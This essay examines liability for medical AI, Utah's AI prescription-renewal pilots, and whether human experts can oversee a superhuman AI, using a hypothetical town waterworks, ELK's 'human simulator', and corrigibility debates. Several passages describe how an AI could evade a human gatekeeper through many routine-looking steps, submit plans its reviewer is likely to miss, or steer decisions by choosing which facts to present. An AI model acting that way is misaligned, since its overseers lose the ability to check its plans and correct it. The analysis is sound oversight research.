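Strict liability applies to products, while a claim about a service usually requires proof of negligence. Courts were traditionally reluctant to call software a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind a chatbot app after her teenage son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida treated the app as a product for her design-defect claims and let them proceed, despite the disclaimers in the company's terms of service. The parties settled in January 2026, before any appeals court reviewed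 the ruling, so it remains one trial judge's view from early in a case. People suing OpenAI have since used similar theories.

Lanphear finds three approaches in recent decisions about software:

- Some judges take each allegedly defective feature, such as parental controls, and ask whether it resembles something in a physical product.
- Others ask whether the whole app is like a product, as a federal judge in Florida did in 2024 when he or she allowed claims against the dating app Grindr.
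- Others allow claims about how software works but reject claims about the ideas it expresses.

The third approach could cause the most trouble for patients, because a chatbot's medical advice consists of words. A patient who took Paxlovid with verapamil could argue that the software was defective because it did not check a drug interaction database. The developer could answer that her complaint is about a false sentence, like one in a book. The patient seems to have the better argument, since the software wrote that sentence in reply to her question, but no appeals court has decided the question.

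Developers can also argue that an AI that reviews records and answers questions is more like an advice nurse than a manufactured object. If that argument succeeded, it would defeat a strict liability claim, but the patient could still sue for negligence. Sharkey (2024), in *A Products Liability Framework for AI*, favours treating AI more like medical products, which are subject to both FDA regulation and lawsuits. She thinks lawsuits and regulation can inform each other as the technology changes. Senators Durbin and Hawley have introduced a bill that would define AI systems as products, though Lanphear thinks Congress is unlikely to pass it.

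The European Union has answered the question by legislation. Its new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software and AI, even when supplied as a service, and companies cannot exclude liability by contract. The directive also lets a court presume that a product was defective if the claimant shows that a defect is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. That should help patients injured by opaque systems, though a court can still consider what the developer told doctors, as it can for drugs and devices.

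### Can a developer rely on the company that deploys its model?

Often one company trains a language model and another organization offers it to patients or doctors. That organization, such as a hospital or a start-up, may add its own instructions, connect the model to its records and put its own name on the product. The developer might then argue that the organization is a sophisticated intermediary and should have warned the patients and doctors itself.

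Under *Webb*, that would be hard to establish with a contract alone, because a supplier has to show that it actually and reasonably relied on a buyer who knew of the specific danger. A large hospital group with its own clinicians and testing staff might qualify as such a buyer, but a start-up that knows little about medicine probably would not. Even the hospital group may not know about a failure that the developer found in its own tests. A deployer can be an expert in its field and still misjudge a particular ingredient, as Johns-Manville did.

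A developer might prefer to compare itself to the silicone supplier in *Artiglio*, which owed no duty to people with breast implants. This comparison is strongest if the deployer has downloaded the model and retrained it, because the developer may then not know how people are using it. It is much weaker if the developer still runs the model on its own computers, because the developer can then update the model, set conditions for medical use and cut off a deployer that ignores them. Special Electric had no comparable control over asbestos after selling it.

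Xu asks whether a hospital's changes break the chain of product liability altogether and shift responsibility to the hospital. The changes should shift responsibility only for faults they introduce. If a model invented citations before the hospital customised it and still does afterwards, the hospital's new instructions should not excuse the developer. The European directive treats a company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control as a manufacturer, but this does not excuse the original maker for a defect that was already there.

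### Utah lets an AI renew prescriptions

In January 2026 Utah agreed to let an AI system from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions that a licensed professional had already written. The state can temporarily waive its own laws for companies testing new AI products. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that the pilot covered 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The AI may not handle controlled substances or change a patient's treatment.

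The contract has three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, according to Healthesystems, doctors review every decision afterwards. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Doctronic described a lighter check for the second phase, in which it would sample 10% of cases. The third phase would use random samples. The pilot was still in its first phase in August, so a human doctor was approving the prescriptions.

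In a letter dated 20 April and signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and called on the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied the next day that doctors were reviewing every renewal, and promised to involve the board more. The state has since formed a joint working group with the board.

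Doctronic's figures for the first five months are encouraging but limited. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review these recommendations agreed with 91% of them. For the other 9%, the doctor asked for more information and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two doctors approved 97% of the recommendations. For every 1,000 requests, the AI would therefore have issued about 22 renewals that neither doctor approved. Doctors also thought the AI had been too cautious in 31% of the cases it declined to renew, or about 87 in every 1,000 requests.

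The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, who judged whether a renewal was appropriate from information the AI had gathered, so they could easily miss something it had not asked about. In June the American College of Physicians (2026) objected to renewals without a doctor's review and argued that agreement rates alone do not show that the system is safe. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents after about three months, but the system had worked only under a doctor's supervision, so its record does not show how it would perform alone. Utah has begun an independent evaluation. It has also removed one drug from the list and had the terms of use changed to clarify liability, according to slides in State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*.

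Doctronic's system should be compared with ordinary renewals by human doctors, who seem to handle them badly, judging by the response to the montelukast warning. Doctronic says its system checks for drug interactions at every renewal. If it also takes account of new warnings, it could identify patients whose prescriptions nobody has reconsidered for years. It would be less useful if a patient's condition had changed in a way she did not think to report.

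ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a pilot that goes beyond renewals, in which Nolla Health's AI can choose a first prescription for acne from a set of approved skin treatments. A doctor must approve each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the AI will prescribe by itself and a doctor will review its decisions daily. Sara Gerke, a law professor, points out that Utah can waive its own laws but not federal ones, so the company may still need the FDA's permission. The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene in the Doctronic pilot, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

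On 24 November Utah published a draft bill that would set general rules for such systems. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) explains that the bill sorts clinical AI into three classes. An assistive system takes no clinical action until a licensed provider decides. A directive system acts under an approved written protocol, and a provider reviews the action later. An integrated autonomous system diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review. The draft defines meaningful review as a licensed provider's evaluation of "the specific output for the specific individual" before that output reaches the patient.

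That definition comes close to Judge Wisdom's requirement of an individualised medical judgment, and it would stop a company from calling a weekly sample a review. It will be harder to apply to a doctor who looks at every output and approves nearly all of them. Xu imagines a clinic whose staff accept 99% of a chatbot's low-risk ratings, and would consider treating that system as autonomous. But a very accurate system would also have a high acceptance rate, so a court would need to know whether the staff catch its mistakes.

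Under the draft, a company would be held responsible as a provider and would have no immunity from malpractice claims. Doctronic already has a malpractice policy for its AI. The draft would give patients someone to sue when no doctor has seen their case, which is more useful to them than an argument about whether the doctrine applies. Drug manufacturers would still have to decide whom to warn. Under section 6(d), a manufacturer that knows an AI is renewing prescriptions for its drug without a doctor's review may have reason to know that no health-care provider is in a position to act on a new warning, and may then have to warn the patient directly.

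## What would the role require if the product were a superhuman AI?

An AI that acts for somebody should normally consult that person before doing anything important. But the person may not understand what a superhuman AI proposes, and their consent means little if they don't. One suggestion is for the AI to explain its proposal to an expert who can understand it, as a drug company warns a doctor.

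Suppose the council of a town of 30,000 people runs the waterworks with help from an AI. The AI recommends replacing chlorine with a mixture of four additives, in doses that change every minute. It predicts that the mixture will prevent 12 cases of cancer over thirty years by leaving fewer harmful by-products in the water, but that slightly more lead will dissolve from old pipes in 400 houses. No resident can follow the AI's reasons, and few chemists can. The town is the principal and decides through its council, which hires one of those few chemists to review the plan.

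### What the chemist would need

Like the doctor, the chemist would have to act as gatekeeper, translator and selector. To do that, she would need roughly what a good doctor has:

| Condition | In medicine | In the town |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The doctor understands the drug's risks | The chemist can tell when the new treatment would do harm |
| Acquaintance with the principal | The doctor knows the patient's history | The chemist knows the pipes, the river and who drinks the water |
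| Power to refuse | The patient can't lawfully get the drug without a prescription | The waterworks can't change the treatment without the chemist's signature |
| Independence from the maker | The doctor usually gains less than the maker by hiding a risk | The AI's developer neither chooses nor pays the chemist |
| A duty backed by sanctions | A careless doctor risks a lawsuit or the loss of a licence | A careless chemist does too |
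| No way around | Pharmacies need the doctor's prescription | The AI can't send instructions straight to the pumps |
| Final choice | The patient can still refuse | The council can still vote no |

The council could arrange much of this itself. It could require the chemist's signature, pay her the same fee whether or not she approves, and keep the pumps on controls that the AI can't operate. It would be harder to close off every way of bypassing her. An AI allowed to make small adjustments could reach the new treatment in fifty steps that each look routine, so the rule would have to cover the total change as well as each step. An impatient council could also keep hiring chemists until one approved. If each chemist independently has a 5% chance of missing a dangerous flaw, there is a 64% chance that at least one of twenty misses it.

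Sanctions would work less well than they do in medicine. A court normally judges a professional against competent colleagues, so if no other chemist could have found the flaw, the one who approved the plan was not careless. The threat of a lawsuit might stop her from signing without reading, but it can't help her find flaws that nobody in her profession could find. Suing the maker could be difficult too. *How to Count AIs*, a law article, points out that AIs can copy, split and merge, and that a single "agent" is often several instances of different models. Someone has to work out which AI caused the harm before a court can hold anybody accountable. If the town's AI gave parts of the plan to other systems, the council might not know which developer to sue.

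The council's vote also differs somewhat from a patient's consent. Unlike a patient, who can refuse a drug, a resident who opposes the new treatment still gets the water. By the reasoning in *Davis*, the polio vaccine case, the town should tell the 400 households about the lead directly, however good the chemist is, so that they can filter their water or buy bottled water.

No rule can give the chemist the knowledge the role requires. She may not need to understand exactly how the mixture works, just as psychiatrists use ECT without fully understanding it. But psychiatrists have decades of evidence about what ECT does to patients, and she would need comparable evidence about what the mixture does.

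### Where the analogy breaks

A drug's warning is based on evidence from many people. The maker runs trials, the FDA reviews them, and doctors report injuries once the drug is on sale, as they did with chloramphenicol. In the town, the AI may have produced the plan, the predictions and the list of risks, and the chemist may have no other source of evidence.

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu (2021) describe a version of this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. An AI protects a diamond in a vault, using sequences of actions too complicated for people to follow. People judge each plan by the camera footage the AI predicts. That footage can look the same whether the plan keeps the diamond safe, swaps it for a fake, or tampers with the camera.

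They suggest training the AI to answer questions, such as whether the diamond is still there. But people can mark its answers only in cases they can check, and two different systems would earn full marks. A "direct translator" reports what the AI has worked out about the diamond. A "human simulator" reports what a person would conclude from the footage. The two disagree only when the footage would fool a person, which is when the answer matters. If the town's AI were a human simulator and the chemist asked it whether the new water was safe for children, it would give her the conclusion she would have drawn from the sensors herself.

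Christiano and his co-authors wanted a training method that works even in the worst case, and they don't claim to know which of the two systems ordinary training would produce. The Alignment Research Center published their report and a follow-up, *ELK prize results*, which describes how some proposed fixes could fail. One fix was to reward systems whose answers vary more, but a human simulator could earn that reward by choosing at random among the stories that fit the footage.

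The town has a partial remedy that doesn't depend on the AI's honesty. It could test the mixture on old pipes in a laboratory, then in one district, and pay an outside laboratory to measure the lead. These tests might reveal a lead problem within months, but they could not confirm a prediction about cancers over thirty years. Medicine has the same problem with slow harms, such as the eye damage in *Cornish*.

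A drug also doesn't adapt to what its reviewer believes. Chloramphenicol damaged bone marrow whatever Dr. Wolf thought of it. Parke-Davis did adapt to doctors, by sending sales representatives who played down the danger, but the drug stayed the same. An AI that learns from its reviewers' decisions can change both the plan it proposes and how it presents that plan to them.

Suppose the AI considers 10,000 plans, 100 of which would harm people, and the chemist would catch the flaw in 95 of those 100. If the AI submitted a plan at random, the chance of her approving a harmful one would be 1 in 2,000. But if it submits the plan it predicts she is most likely to approve, it could easily submit one of the five she would miss, because a plan with a hidden drawback tends to look better than one whose drawbacks are all visible. Her record of catching ordinary mistakes would then be a poor guide to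 whether this plan is safe. This could happen even if the AI weren't trying to deceive her.

The division of knowledge changes too. A doctor knows less than the maker about the drug but more about the patient, which is the main reason for putting a doctor in between. A superhuman system with the town's maintenance records, water samples and health statistics could know more than the chemist about both the treatment and the town. The Canadian test in *Hollis* requires the intermediary to know nearly as much as the maker, and no human chemist would. She could still be useful, but more as an auditor than as a doctor. She might notice that the records are wrong, perhaps because a plumber never logged the pipes he replaced, and she can ask questions that the developer would prefer to avoid.

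Finally, many actions may come too fast for anybody to review. The town's AI would change the doses 1,440 times a day, and a chemist who spent ten minutes on each change could review only 48 in an eight-hour day. She would do better to approve limits in advance, such as a maximum for each additive and an automatic return to chlorine if lead at any test tap passes a set level. But these limits would fail if a pollutant entered the river overnight and every safe response lay outside them.

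*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) argues that we cannot rely on existing institutions alone, because AI is developing faster than they adapt. It says commercial aviation took 50 years to cut its death rate roughly a hundredfold. Courts took about three decades to develop the learned intermediary doctrine, for products that changed far more slowly than AI does.

### Does choosing the facts require a model of the town's values?

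Even if everything the AI tells the chemist is true, somebody has to choose which truths she hears. That choice bears on the distinction between intent alignment and value alignment. Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, calls an AI aligned with an operator, H, if it is "trying to do what H wants it to do," which he called intent alignment in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021). Value alignment is the more demanding goal that an AI acts on a correct model of what is good, or of what its principal values. In Christiano's example, an assistant who buys apples for somebody who prefers oranges is still intent-aligned, because the assistant was trying to buy what that person wanted.

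An AI might get by with intent alignment alone if it can ask what the town wants when it isn't sure. Christiano says it should decide whether to ask by estimating how much the decision matters to the operator, how likely its current guess is to be right, and how annoying the question would be. So it needs some model of the operator to know when to ask, though he accepts that it will sometimes get this wrong.

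Deciding what to include seems to require a better model. Suppose the new treatment has 1,000 predictable consequences and the chemist has time to study ten. One council would most want to know about the 12 cancers. Another would care more about the 400 houses, especially if poor families rent most of them. A third would want to know that the new equipment will raise every household's water bill by a fifth. The chemist could choose about 2.6 × 10²³ different lists of ten. All of them could be accurate, but some would lead the council to opposite decisions.

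The law of informed consent avoids this difficulty by basing disclosure on what a reasonable person in the patient's position would want to know. Nobody has to write that person's values down, because doctors, judges and jurors can draw on their own experience of being human. They can still misjudge what patients want to hear, as Tarn's study of blood-pressure drugs suggests.

The researcher Stuart Armstrong makes the general argument with a different example in *The limits of corrigibility* (2018). An ageing billionaire asks his valet for the family photo albums while he decides how to divide his money among his grandnephews. He won't have time to look through them all, so the valet can change the will by choosing which photos go on top. A representative selection would be fairer, but it's unclear what it should represent if the billionaire says he cares only about kindness and the valet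 knows that he also likes flattery.

Armstrong considers forbidding the AI to use lies, threats and other manipulative techniques. He thinks this fails if the AI can lead people to the same beliefs through a pleasant conversation. Ruling that out would require comparing what the person ends up believing with what they ought to have believed, which requires an account of the person's true values. An AI that had worked out those values could act on them directly, so keeping the person in control would add little.

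If Armstrong is right, using an intermediary brings back the problem of value alignment. Hiring the chemist protects the council from the AI's powers of persuasion, but she has to choose from the ten consequences the AI gave her. To do that, she needs her own idea of what the council cares about, which her training in chemistry doesn't provide. The difficulty has persisted since 2018. Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, argues that it is very hard to draw a principled line between informing people and manipulating them, because their goals are unsettled and open to influence.

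### How little might be enough?

Christiano had already replied in *Corrigibility* (2017), which describes an AI that helps its users find and correct its mistakes, stay informed about what it is doing, and remain in effective control. He argues that such an AI, which he calls corrigible, doesn't need a particularly accurate model of human preferences. It only has to predict that people want a robot to turn off when they press the off button, and that they don't want it to lie to them. In *Act based agents* he likewise says that even an AI with "the vaguest understanding of humans" could guess that the user would not approve of being killed.

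This reply works quite well for the town. To put lead on the list, the AI has to predict that the council would care about lead, but not how many cancers it would accept in exchange for less of it. A crude rule might be to report anything that could make people ill, cost more than a fixed sum or prove hard to reverse. If that cut 1,000 consequences to 40, the chemist could read all 40 and question the AI about the other 960. Armstrong's point still holds for a list too long to read, since ordering it requires some idea of how much each item matters. But a poor order does less damage when the reader can search the whole list.

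Christiano also thinks small errors would tend to correct themselves. An AI with a slightly wrong idea of what people want can still tell that they would like it to have a better one. He compares this to walking along the bottom of a ravine instead of on a balance beam. In his replies to Armstrong, he suggests that the user ask the AI what it is trying to achieve in a conversation. If it says it wants to change the user's mind, the user can tell it to stop, and if it lies, further questions may expose the lie. Armstrong answers that the valet could truthfully say he was helping the billionaire write his will as well as possible.

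Another researcher, Wei Dai, raised a harder case in the same discussion. Suppose the AI is completely honest, but its understanding of moral philosophy is biased, and its efforts to be clear happen to make its arguments very convincing. The user could ask many questions, get honest answers and still form a mistaken belief about what matters. The AI would then faithfully serve the mistaken user. Dai worried that small errors of this kind could compound, particularly if people have only a vague idea of how they want their values to develop. Christiano agreed that this was a real problem but thought it less urgent than alignment. He suggested that compulsory schooling, new kinds of work and other social changes may have shifted people's values more than AI will, in ways they did not choose.

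Dai's objection matters little for the water decision, because the council already knows it doesn't want residents to get ill. The objection matters more if the council asks the AI what a good town would look like in fifty years. People's opinions about that are much less settled, and a chemist is no better qualified to judge than anyone else.

Christiano and colleagues rely on a similar distinction in their 2021 report. They think it may be enough for an AI to answer questions that people already understand, such as whether they are safe and healthy. People could settle the harder questions later, when they are wiser. In one of their examples, an AI that knows about viruses advises people who think that miasma, or bad air, causes flu. It doesn't have to teach them about germs. If ten guests fall ill after a party, it can say that miasma was there if they caught flu, but not if somebody poisoned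 them. The town's chemist may likewise have no concept for how the mixture works, but she can still ask whether it will make anybody ill.

They admit that this method would not detect subtle manipulation. They imagine a brilliant marketer picking a ten-second advertisement that leads a viewer, five years later, to devote himself to making paperclips. Looking back, he sees nothing wrong. They tentatively suggest comparing him with versions of himself who saw other advertisements that had looked equally harmless. If almost all of those versions think making paperclips is a bad idea, the advertisement probably caused his devotion to it.

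The town could use a rough version of this test without any theory of value. It could give each of 50 panels of residents a different accurate summary of the plan. If 48 panels voted no, and one of the two that voted yes had read the AI's preferred summary, the council would have good reason to be suspicious. The result wouldn't be conclusive, because that summary might be the only one to include a vital fact.

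Recent technical work has focused on control. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, formally define a version of corrigibility and show that it implies proper shutdown behaviour and preserves human autonomy. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) presents a way to turn nearly any goal into one that lets people correct the AI or shut it down, without worsening the AI's performance. Methods like these could ensure that the council can stop the new treatment at any time, but the council still depends on what the chemist has heard to know when to stop it.

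Seth Herd, who writes about alignment, expects developers to aim for something like Christiano's modest goal. In *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* (2024), Herd calls this goal "do-what-I-mean-and-check" and says it avoids having to specify human values precisely. A commenter on Herd's *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (2025) objected that an AI also has to weigh how a request would affect other people, which requires it to understand and apply human values. Herd agreed that this takes a fairly good grasp of human values, and thought current models already have one.

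The commenter's objection applies to the water too. The river carries the town's waste water to a second town downstream, whose residents have no vote on the council. A chemist who owed a duty only to the council might not mention those residents, even if she knew the new additives would reach their taps. Either the first town would have to extend her duty to them, or the second town would need its own chemist.

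## Can human experts stand between a superhuman AI and the person it serves?

The town's chemist would have to review advice from a system that knows more chemistry than she does. Doctors and mathematicians already review the work of AI systems that match or outperform them at particular tasks. Doctors often miss the AI's mistakes, while mathematicians can reliably verify some results that no mathematician had found. Much of the difference comes from whether the expert can check the work without relying on the AI.

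### When the AI is wrong

Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, X-rays of the breast, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. In fact the researchers had simulated the system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish its credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

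| Radiologist's experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists had the mammogram in front of them, so they had the evidence they needed to disagree with the AI. A good AI would be wrong much less often than 12 times in 40, so the experiment is a poor guide to how many patients would suffer. But radiologists might notice a smaller share of a good AI's errors than they did in the experiment, because people tend to stop looking for mistakes they rarely see.

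Giving doctors the AI's sources may not help much. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors answered medical questions before and after seeing a language model's answer, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the model's answer came with a supporting citation, doctors who had been wrong accepted 77% of its correct answers, but doctors who had been right also accepted 65% of its incorrect ones. Without such a citation, the figures were 34% and 8%. Doctors shown supporting citations were therefore more likely to agree with the model and worse at telling when they shouldn't, though the questions with and without these citations may have differed in other ways, so the citations may not explain the whole gap.

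Automation bias in the strict sense, where a doctor gives up a correct answer for the machine's wrong one, can be rare. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung samples with and without an AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings. The pathologist gave the same wrong answer in 93 of them, but had also been wrong without the AI in 81 of those. Pathologists went from right to wrong by following the AI in only 12 readings, and from wrong to right with its help in 477.

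The AI clearly helped those pathologists, but they were not much of a check on it. They ended up agreeing with more than three-quarters of its errors, mostly on samples they had misread on their own. An expert is a good safeguard only if she tends to be right when the AI is wrong, and cases that are hard for the AI are often hard for the expert too.

Doctors do not always defer to AI. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial in real clinics, where researchers compared doctors' notes on patients who had used a chatbot before the visit with notes on patients who had not. A program could distinguish the two sets little better than chance, so the doctors do not seem to have copied the chatbot's assessments. They could easily check the chatbot's work by questioning and examining each patient themselves. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence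 of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites evidence that people defer more to an AI when its output is harder to verify. This suggests that the chemist would be more likely to defer, since hardly anyone could verify the plans the chemist's AI would produce.

### Does a human reviewer improve on the AI?

A reviewer who misses many errors is still worth having if she removes more than she adds. In a 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments on people, AI systems and the two working together. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises their results. The same team's larger follow-up, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), uses 1,955 comparisons with people working alone, of which 171 also tested the AI alone. Both analyses measure differences in *g*, the gap between two average scores in standard deviations:

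| People working with AI, compared with | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People alone or AI alone, whichever did better | −0.23 | −0.35 |

A gain of 0.53 would move an average person to roughly the 70th percentile of people working without AI. But people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. In the 2024 data, the combination outscored either alone when people were better at the task (+0.46), but adding a person lowered the score when the AI was better (−0.54), as a superhuman AI is by definition.

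The results varied widely between experiments, and the second comparison is demanding because nobody knows beforehand whether the person or the AI will do better. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also notes that the 2024 researchers found no overall loss or gain in experiments from 2022 and 2023, and that human-AI teams showed losses when making decisions but gains when creating content. The follow-up again found a loss with newer systems, so old technology probably doesn't explain it.

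Trials with doctors have had similar results. Fifty American doctors in a 2024 trial worked through written cases with or without a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports a median score of 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues tested using AI as a first or a second opinion. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that doctors did better with either arrangement than with ordinary reference sources, but doctors using AI again showed no clear advantage over the AI alone.

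Some invented numbers show how a careful reviewer can make a very good AI worse. Suppose that she rejects 40% of its bad recommendations and 3% of its good ones, and that it makes 1,000 recommendations:

| AI's accuracy | Bad recommendations rejected | Good recommendations rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40 of 100 | 27 of 900 |
| 95% | 20 of 50 | about 29 of 950 |
| 99% | 4 of 10 | about 30 of 990 |

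If rejecting a good recommendation does as much harm as accepting a bad one, she helps when 90% of the AI's recommendations are good but does net harm when 95% are. At 99%, she rejects more than seven good recommendations for each bad one she rejects. Her skill hasn't changed, but the AI makes fewer errors for her to catch. In practice, she might also become less careful. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a 2022 experiment in which recruiters with a higher-quality AI read applications less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one.

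She can still be useful at 99% if a bad recommendation is much worse than a missed good one. Rejecting a sound plan for the town's water means keeping chlorine for another year, while accepting a dangerous one could poison thousands of people. If accepting a dangerous plan is a hundred times worse, catching four of them far outweighs 30 needless refusals. The experiments mostly measure average accuracy, so they can understate what a reviewer contributes when errors are rare and disastrous. But the table assumes that she catches 40% of the dangerous plans, and an AI that has learned what she approves might send her the ones she would miss.

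In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* on the best large trial of AI with human experts, in which researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to breast screening with or without AI. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, without raising more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, although that difference may have been due to chance. Interim results had shown 44% less reading work for the radiologists using AI.

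This trial is compatible with Dratsch's experiment because the Swedish radiologists had a real and fairly accurate AI system, which also helped decide where they should spend their time. Only the mammograms with the highest risk scores went to two readers. The trial shows that radiologists did better with AI than without it, but it had no AI-only group, so it can't show whether they improved on the AI. Women choosing between the two kinds of screening on offer mainly needed to know which worked better. The person served by a superhuman system would also want to know what the expert was adding.

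### Checking a proof is easier than finding one

Mathematicians have a stronger way to check a machine's work. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presents an algorithm, discovered by Anthropic's model Claude, that speeds up several famous problems. One is 3SUM, which asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps for a list of n numbers, and a branch of computer science had worked from the hypothesis that nobody could do substantially better. The new method takes about n to the power 1.9992. Ignoring constant factors, that would save only about 1% of the steps for a million numbers, but the algorithm disproves the hypothesis.

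The problem also shows why checking an answer can be easier than finding one. A list of a million numbers contains about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ possible triples. Anyone who finds three numbers that add up to zero can name them, and a child can check the sum. It doesn't matter how the finder got the answer or whether he is honest. But if he says the list contains no such triple, he can't prove it by naming three numbers.

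A mathematical proof makes even that sort of claim checkable by breaking the argument into small steps, each of which must follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Mathematicians can write these steps as code for Lean, a program that checks each one and rejects the proof if any fails. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes how such checking eases a "trust bottleneck", since no researcher can personally verify every result she relies on. Claude had checked the main results of the 3SUM paper in Lean, so Alman and Vassilevska Williams did not have to check every step by eye.

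The human experts acted mainly as translators. They simplified and strengthened the algorithm, extended it to other problems, and rewrote it so that more people could follow it. They also took full responsibility for the paper, somewhat as a doctor does by signing a prescription. They were well prepared for the job because, by their account, they had already tried similar approaches with other algebraic identities, without success.

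Once the AI had shown that a faster 3SUM algorithm existed, other experts went further and found one that was easier to understand. By 17 November, Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026) had a different algorithm, described in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)*, that avoids the most difficult machinery and takes about five pages to explain.

Experts' translation can also lag behind the AI's results. In October Anthropic posted *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). 3-SAT is the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a certain kind of logical formula, and the algorithm refutes another central hypothesis, that the time required must grow exponentially with the number of variables. The paper has a Lean proof but is labeled "Human understanding: some parts". People can therefore know that a result is true before anybody fully understands why. That may be tolerable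 for a while with a theorem, but a council deciding about its water would need to know at least when the result might fail to apply.

### What people still have to check

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model, reporting progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had ruined an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. The withdrawal rate is very low, but it reflects only errors found within a day.

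About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, and none of the three withdrawn papers did. But *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Xena Project's blog about formal mathematics, explains that somebody must first check that the code states the right theorem. It gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. The two lines state something false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

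Lean would reject any proof of that false statement, but it would accept a proof of a statement that was accidentally too easy. In about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a lesser result from the same paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved more, but a reader who saw that the paper came with Lean code might easily assume it did.

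Reading a theorem's statement is usually far less work than reading its proof. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long, but a mathematician can read its statement in a minute. Other statements are harder to read. The company Axiom proved the classification of finite simple groups, a huge theorem about symmetry, and its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome AI's help with such work but warn that doing it hastily could cause lasting damage.

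The checking program can also have faults. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models became very good this year at finding bugs in proof checkers, including Lean's own. Some people feared that an AI might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner had not seen one do so unless somebody asked it to, but he built a checker with a proof of its own reliability. In November, mathematicians used it to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. They could trust the proof, even though the AI outperformed them, because they had checked it with a much simpler program that they had good reason to trust.

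### Why advice is harder to check than a proof

The town's chemist has nothing like Lean. Claiming that the new water is safe resembles claiming that a list contains no triple, since both are claims that something will not occur. But no chain of logical steps can prove that the water is safe, because its safety depends on old pipes, river water and human bodies. The AI could prove that lead stays below a limit in a mathematical model of the pipes. The hardest part of the chemist's job may then be deciding whether the model fits the town, much as a mathematician has to decide whether the Lean code states the right theorem.

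The chemist also has no track record to rely on. Radiologists learn fairly soon from biopsies whether a suspicious mammogram showed cancer, so researchers can measure how often radiologists and their AI are right. Nobody can build a similar record for a plan the town will carry out only once.

A proof is also complete in a way that advice is not, because no further fact can make the theorem false if every step follows. One more fact about the water, however, could reverse the council's decision. The question of what the town should do also has no formal statement to check an answer against, because the residents disagree about how to weigh illness against cost.

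The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, so the chemist may not be able to follow the AI's reasoning and judge it as she would a colleague's.

Much practical advice is harder to check than a theorem but easier to check than the town's plan. An engineer can run an AI's computer program on thousands of test cases, and a doctor can compare a dose with the label. Even open-ended advice usually contains some claims that an expert can check in ways like these. The expert can protect people by insisting on checking those claims separately, as long as nobody mistakes the checks for approval of the whole plan.

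### Warning the experts about broken cryptography

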